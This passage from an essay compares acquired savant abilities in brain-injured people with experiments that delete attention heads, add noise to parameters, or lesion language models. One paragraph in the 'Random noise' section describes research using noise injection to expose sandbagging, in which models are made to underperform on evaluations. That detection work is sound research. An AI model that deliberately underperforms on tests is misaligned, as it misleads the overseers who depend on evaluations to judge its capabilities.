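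This result supports the latency argument better than any of the human cases. The same model failed before the cut and succeeded after it with no learning in between, so it must already have stored the facts. But the cut released only the recall of single facts, and the trimmed model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong. The benefit also varied a lot. GPT-J did not improve on a harder set of open-ended questions, and another model, Llama 2, gained only two points on the factual ones. Trimming also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

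### Parts that help one task and hurt another

In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) suggest that competition between tasks explains why training leaves a model with parts that lower its scores. They studied attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. In three models with about three billion parameters each, they switched off each head in turn and shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most with a given task. They then tried all 175 combinations of up to three heads from the shortlist and tested the best combination on new questions.

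Scores rose for all 12 combinations of model and task. Nine of the gains were under three percentage points, but one model's arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

A simplified version of their theory shows how this can happen. Suppose a model receives a number *U*, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and multiplies it by a coefficient *t*. In task A, *U* is irrelevant, so *t* should be 0. In task B, the answer depends on *aU*, so *t* should be *a*. If the two tasks are equally common, training minimises the average squared error,

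½*t*² + ½(*t* − *a*)²

which is lowest at *t* = *a*/2. With *a* = 2, the trained model uses *t* = 1 and has an error of 1 on each task. Deleting the head that carries *U* sets *t* to 0. The error on task A then falls from 1 to 0, while the error on task B rises from 1 to 4.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified attention model, ordinary training concentrates the disputed information in particular heads, so deleting one can have this effect. They do not claim to have shown that this explains the gains in the three language models.

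In this example, the intact model makes the best compromise between two tasks, and the damage improves one at the expense of the other, so the gain does not reveal a hidden talent. Damage to the outer frontal lobes seems to have a similar effect in people, since it helped patients solve matchstick puzzles but made their ideas less original. If brains contain many such compromises, we should expect a few narrow gains after injury, usually with a loss elsewhere.

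*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that silencing a small number of influential attention heads made models more accurate, but accuracy collapsed once the number reached the hundreds. The study attributes the early gains to competition between circuits.

Suppression can also help produce the right answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". In each of three models, the researchers found an attention head that helped by making the repeated name less likely. When they replaced its output with an average, the preference for the correct name weakened. Removing the suppression therefore pushed the models towards a mistake, much as the loss of restraint in dementia can produce answers that are unusual but not good.

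### Random noise

Random noise imitates a head injury better than these cuts do, because a head injury is less precise. Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found that noise could raise the scores of models made to underperform, though how often it worked varied by model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reproduced the effect in one kind of model.

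Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that noise can also help ordinary models. They made 500 copies of each model and added a small random number to every parameter. On school mathematics problems, 64% of the copies of a 32-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the original, but none of the copies of a half-billion-parameter model did. The noise that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and noise did not help an untrained model. Gan and Isola conclude that a "thicket" of specialists surrounds a large trained model.

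To put the specialists to use, they made up to 5,000 noisy copies, scored each on 200 practice questions, and answered new questions by combining the answers of the best 50 in a vote. They checked the source of the gains in one model with three billion parameters. On 19.0% of the mathematics questions, the original model's answer was right but in a form that the test did not accept. On another 12.3%, the vote corrected a wrong answer.

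Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any parameters. They made each version of a model by adding a random number to its score for each possible next token. These numbers stayed the same for the whole test, so each version had a fixed, arbitrary bias towards some words. They then selected the best versions and combined their answers by vote, as Gan and Isola had done.

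On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised one model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%. Noise in the parameters raised it to 74.7% with the same number of versions. Sampling several answers from the unmodified model and taking a vote gave 77.7%. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from choosing among varied answers and did not require expert copies.

Some of the gains did not reflect skill. On a test of classifying chemical reactions, a vote among noisy copies of a small model scored 24.9%, far better than a vote among ordinary samples. But 76% of its answers were the most common class, and always giving that answer would have scored 31.9%.

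Dufour and colleagues tested language models of up to seven billion parameters, so larger models may have real specialists nearby. The single noisy copy is a better comparison with a savant than the vote, because an injured person has only one brain. Gan and Isola report that the best single copy did substantially better than the original, though usually much worse than the vote.

### How much the search adds

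Premise 3 of the latency argument is that damage adds no information. This is true of one random change, but a researcher who makes 1,000 random changes and keeps the best one adds information by choosing. The choice adds at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of 1,024 possibilities. The table gives the limit for larger searches.

| Choice | Possibilities | Most information the choice can add |
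| --- | --- | --- |
| The best of 1,000 noisy copies | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Up to three heads out of 500 | About 21 million | 24 bits |
| The best 50 of 5,000 noisy copies | About 10¹²⁰ | 400 bits |

A search can also make damage look useful when it is not. Suppose 1,000 damaged copies all guess at random on 200 questions with four options each. They will average about 25%, but the luckiest will score about 35%. On new questions, that copy will fall back to about 25%. So the gains that Sharma's and Nguyen's groups measured on separate questions are more convincing than a high score on the questions used for the search.

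When a gain does carry over to new questions, the search can have supplied only a little of the information the model needed. Ten bits might be enough to choose an answer format but not to describe how to solve a competition problem, so nearly all of that ability must have come from the original training.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, argue more generally for latent abilities. For each layer of a model, they trained one list of numbers, which the model adds to its internal state whatever the question is. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. A standard training method that adjusts about 200 times as many parameters reached 74.5%. Because the added numbers are the same for every question, the model must use its original parameters to distinguish one question from another.

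The method did not work on harder subjects in copies of a model saved early in pre-training, which suggests the ability has to form before a constant push can bring it out. Gröger and colleagues think random noise helps when it happens to push a model in a suitable direction. However, their lists of numbers could also store a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words, which the models could have learned only from the new examples. So even when a constant push works, that is not enough to show that the ability was already there.

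People who collect savant cases are also searching, in a sense, because they pick out the rare injuries that preceded a new talent. There is roughly one known acquired savant for every 21 million mild head injuries. Even if each savant had the luckiest of 21 million random changes to the brain, that luck would supply only about 24 bits of information, far too little to describe where the notes are on a piano. This objection therefore barely weakens premise 3.

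### How models make up for missing parts

Deleting part of a language model often does less harm than expected because later parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt, which removed that layer's support for the answer. A later attention layer then often supported the answer more strongly, and some of the last layers, which normally make the leading answer less likely, did so less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost support.

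Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of repair after removing single heads from models of several families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, but sometimes the later parts of the model more than made up for the loss.

It is tempting to think that the later parts detect the damage and respond to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are doing what they always do. In four models, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal for judging whether a statement was true. They then varied this signal by degrees, using a dose *λ* that is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution *E* of a later unit to the model's verdict roughly followed a straight line:

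*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*

Here *own* is what the unit contributes independently of the signal, and *γ* is a fixed number that sets how the unit responds to the signal. Suppose *own* is 1 and *γ* is −3. In the intact model, the unit contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the verdict. Without the signal, it contributes 1, which counts toward the verdict. An observer who saw only the second result might think the unit was compensating for the loss.

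Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights with a negative *γ*. Ahmad and colleagues chose units connected with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions do not apply to whole models. They also tested only one kind of judgement in detail, which is too little to establish their claim that self-repair has a single explanation.

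If this interpretation is right, some of what looks like compensation in models is really disinhibition. Intact models contain parts that suppress the model's own answers, as brains do according to premise 4. But in these experiments, removing that suppression helped preserve the answer the model was already giving and did not produce a new ability.

### Do damaged models fail as patients do?

Other researchers compare damaged models directly with patients, mostly people with aphasia. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports that damaging selected "experts", the specialised sub-networks in some models, can reproduce the language of Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and effortful, while in Wernicke's it is fluent but often makes little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) proposes using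 damaged models as stand-ins for patients.

The most specific match comes from *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), in which damaged models named pictures. Particular kinds of damage reproduced the full mix of errors made by individual stroke survivors, though the models said a word that sounds like the right one, such as "hat" for "cat", much less often than some patients do.

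Roll, Kries and colleagues are more sceptical in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). They damaged five small models in 2,528 ways and compared the output with 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but in very different proportions than in the human texts. They conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised and are not an inevitable result of disrupting language. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes this dispute and uses the types of aphasia only as labels for what goes wrong in a model, without assuming that the model's parts correspond to brain regions.

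The two sets of results may be compatible. A researcher who can damage a model in many ways can probably find one that matches a given patient on a single test, even if damaged models in general do not resemble patients. The match would mean more if the same damage also predicted that patient's errors on a different test. These studies concern abilities that damage takes away, so even a perfect match would do little to explain abilities that appear after an injury.

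### Comparing the mechanisms

Models have a reasonable counterpart for some of the proposed explanations of acquired savant abilities, but not for all of them.

| Explanation in people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disinhibition | Deleting a part that opposes an answer or serves a competing task | The known gains are on ordinary test questions |
| Compensation | Self-repair by later layers | It happens at once and involves no learning |
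| Drive | None | A model has no urge to practise |
| Practice | Further training | Researchers decide whether it happens |

The lack of drive matters most, because the main rival to the latent-capacity hypothesis relies on drive. Some damaged models do repeat themselves. Roll and colleagues found that this was more common after damage to feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than after damage to attention. But a model with fixed parameters learns nothing from repeating itself, whereas a patient who draws 500 fish will probably get better at drawing them. Experiments on damaged models therefore leave out practice, which may explain most of the human cases.

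That omission also makes the experiments clear. Researchers can do things with a model that are impossible with a patient. They can copy it, damage one copy, and give both the same test a minute later. They can apply thousands of other changes of the same size to see whether the first was special, or apply half the damage, as Ahmad's group did with half doses. They can then restore the original exactly.

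### Do the human cases matter for AI?

The human cases are arguably worth taking seriously because they give us a reason not to assume that an untested ability is absent. Before Derek Amato's concussion, nobody had a reason to test whether he could improvise on the piano, and a developer who tests a model on only a few tasks may know just as little about its other abilities. *Artificial and Biological Intelligence*, an older essay, also uses savants and people with aphasia to argue against the idea of a single, general intelligence. If abilities can vary this independently, a model's weakness in one area is a poor guide to its strength in another.

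The cases also suggest that a profile of skills can change abruptly. A developer who removes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run would check for lost abilities, but the savant cases may be a reason to check for new ones too.

However, both pieces of advice have better support from models than from people. The arithmetic score that rose by 13 points after the removal of at most three heads was measured in a known system, both before and after the change. Someone who disbelieved every savant story would still have good reason to retest a modified model. The human cases add little to that evidence because their baselines are poor.

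The comparison could lead a developer to look for genius and miss smaller gains. In stories about savants, a brain injury reveals a brilliant hidden talent. The gains in damaged models have mostly been more modest, such as recalling a rare fact or putting an answer where the test expects it.
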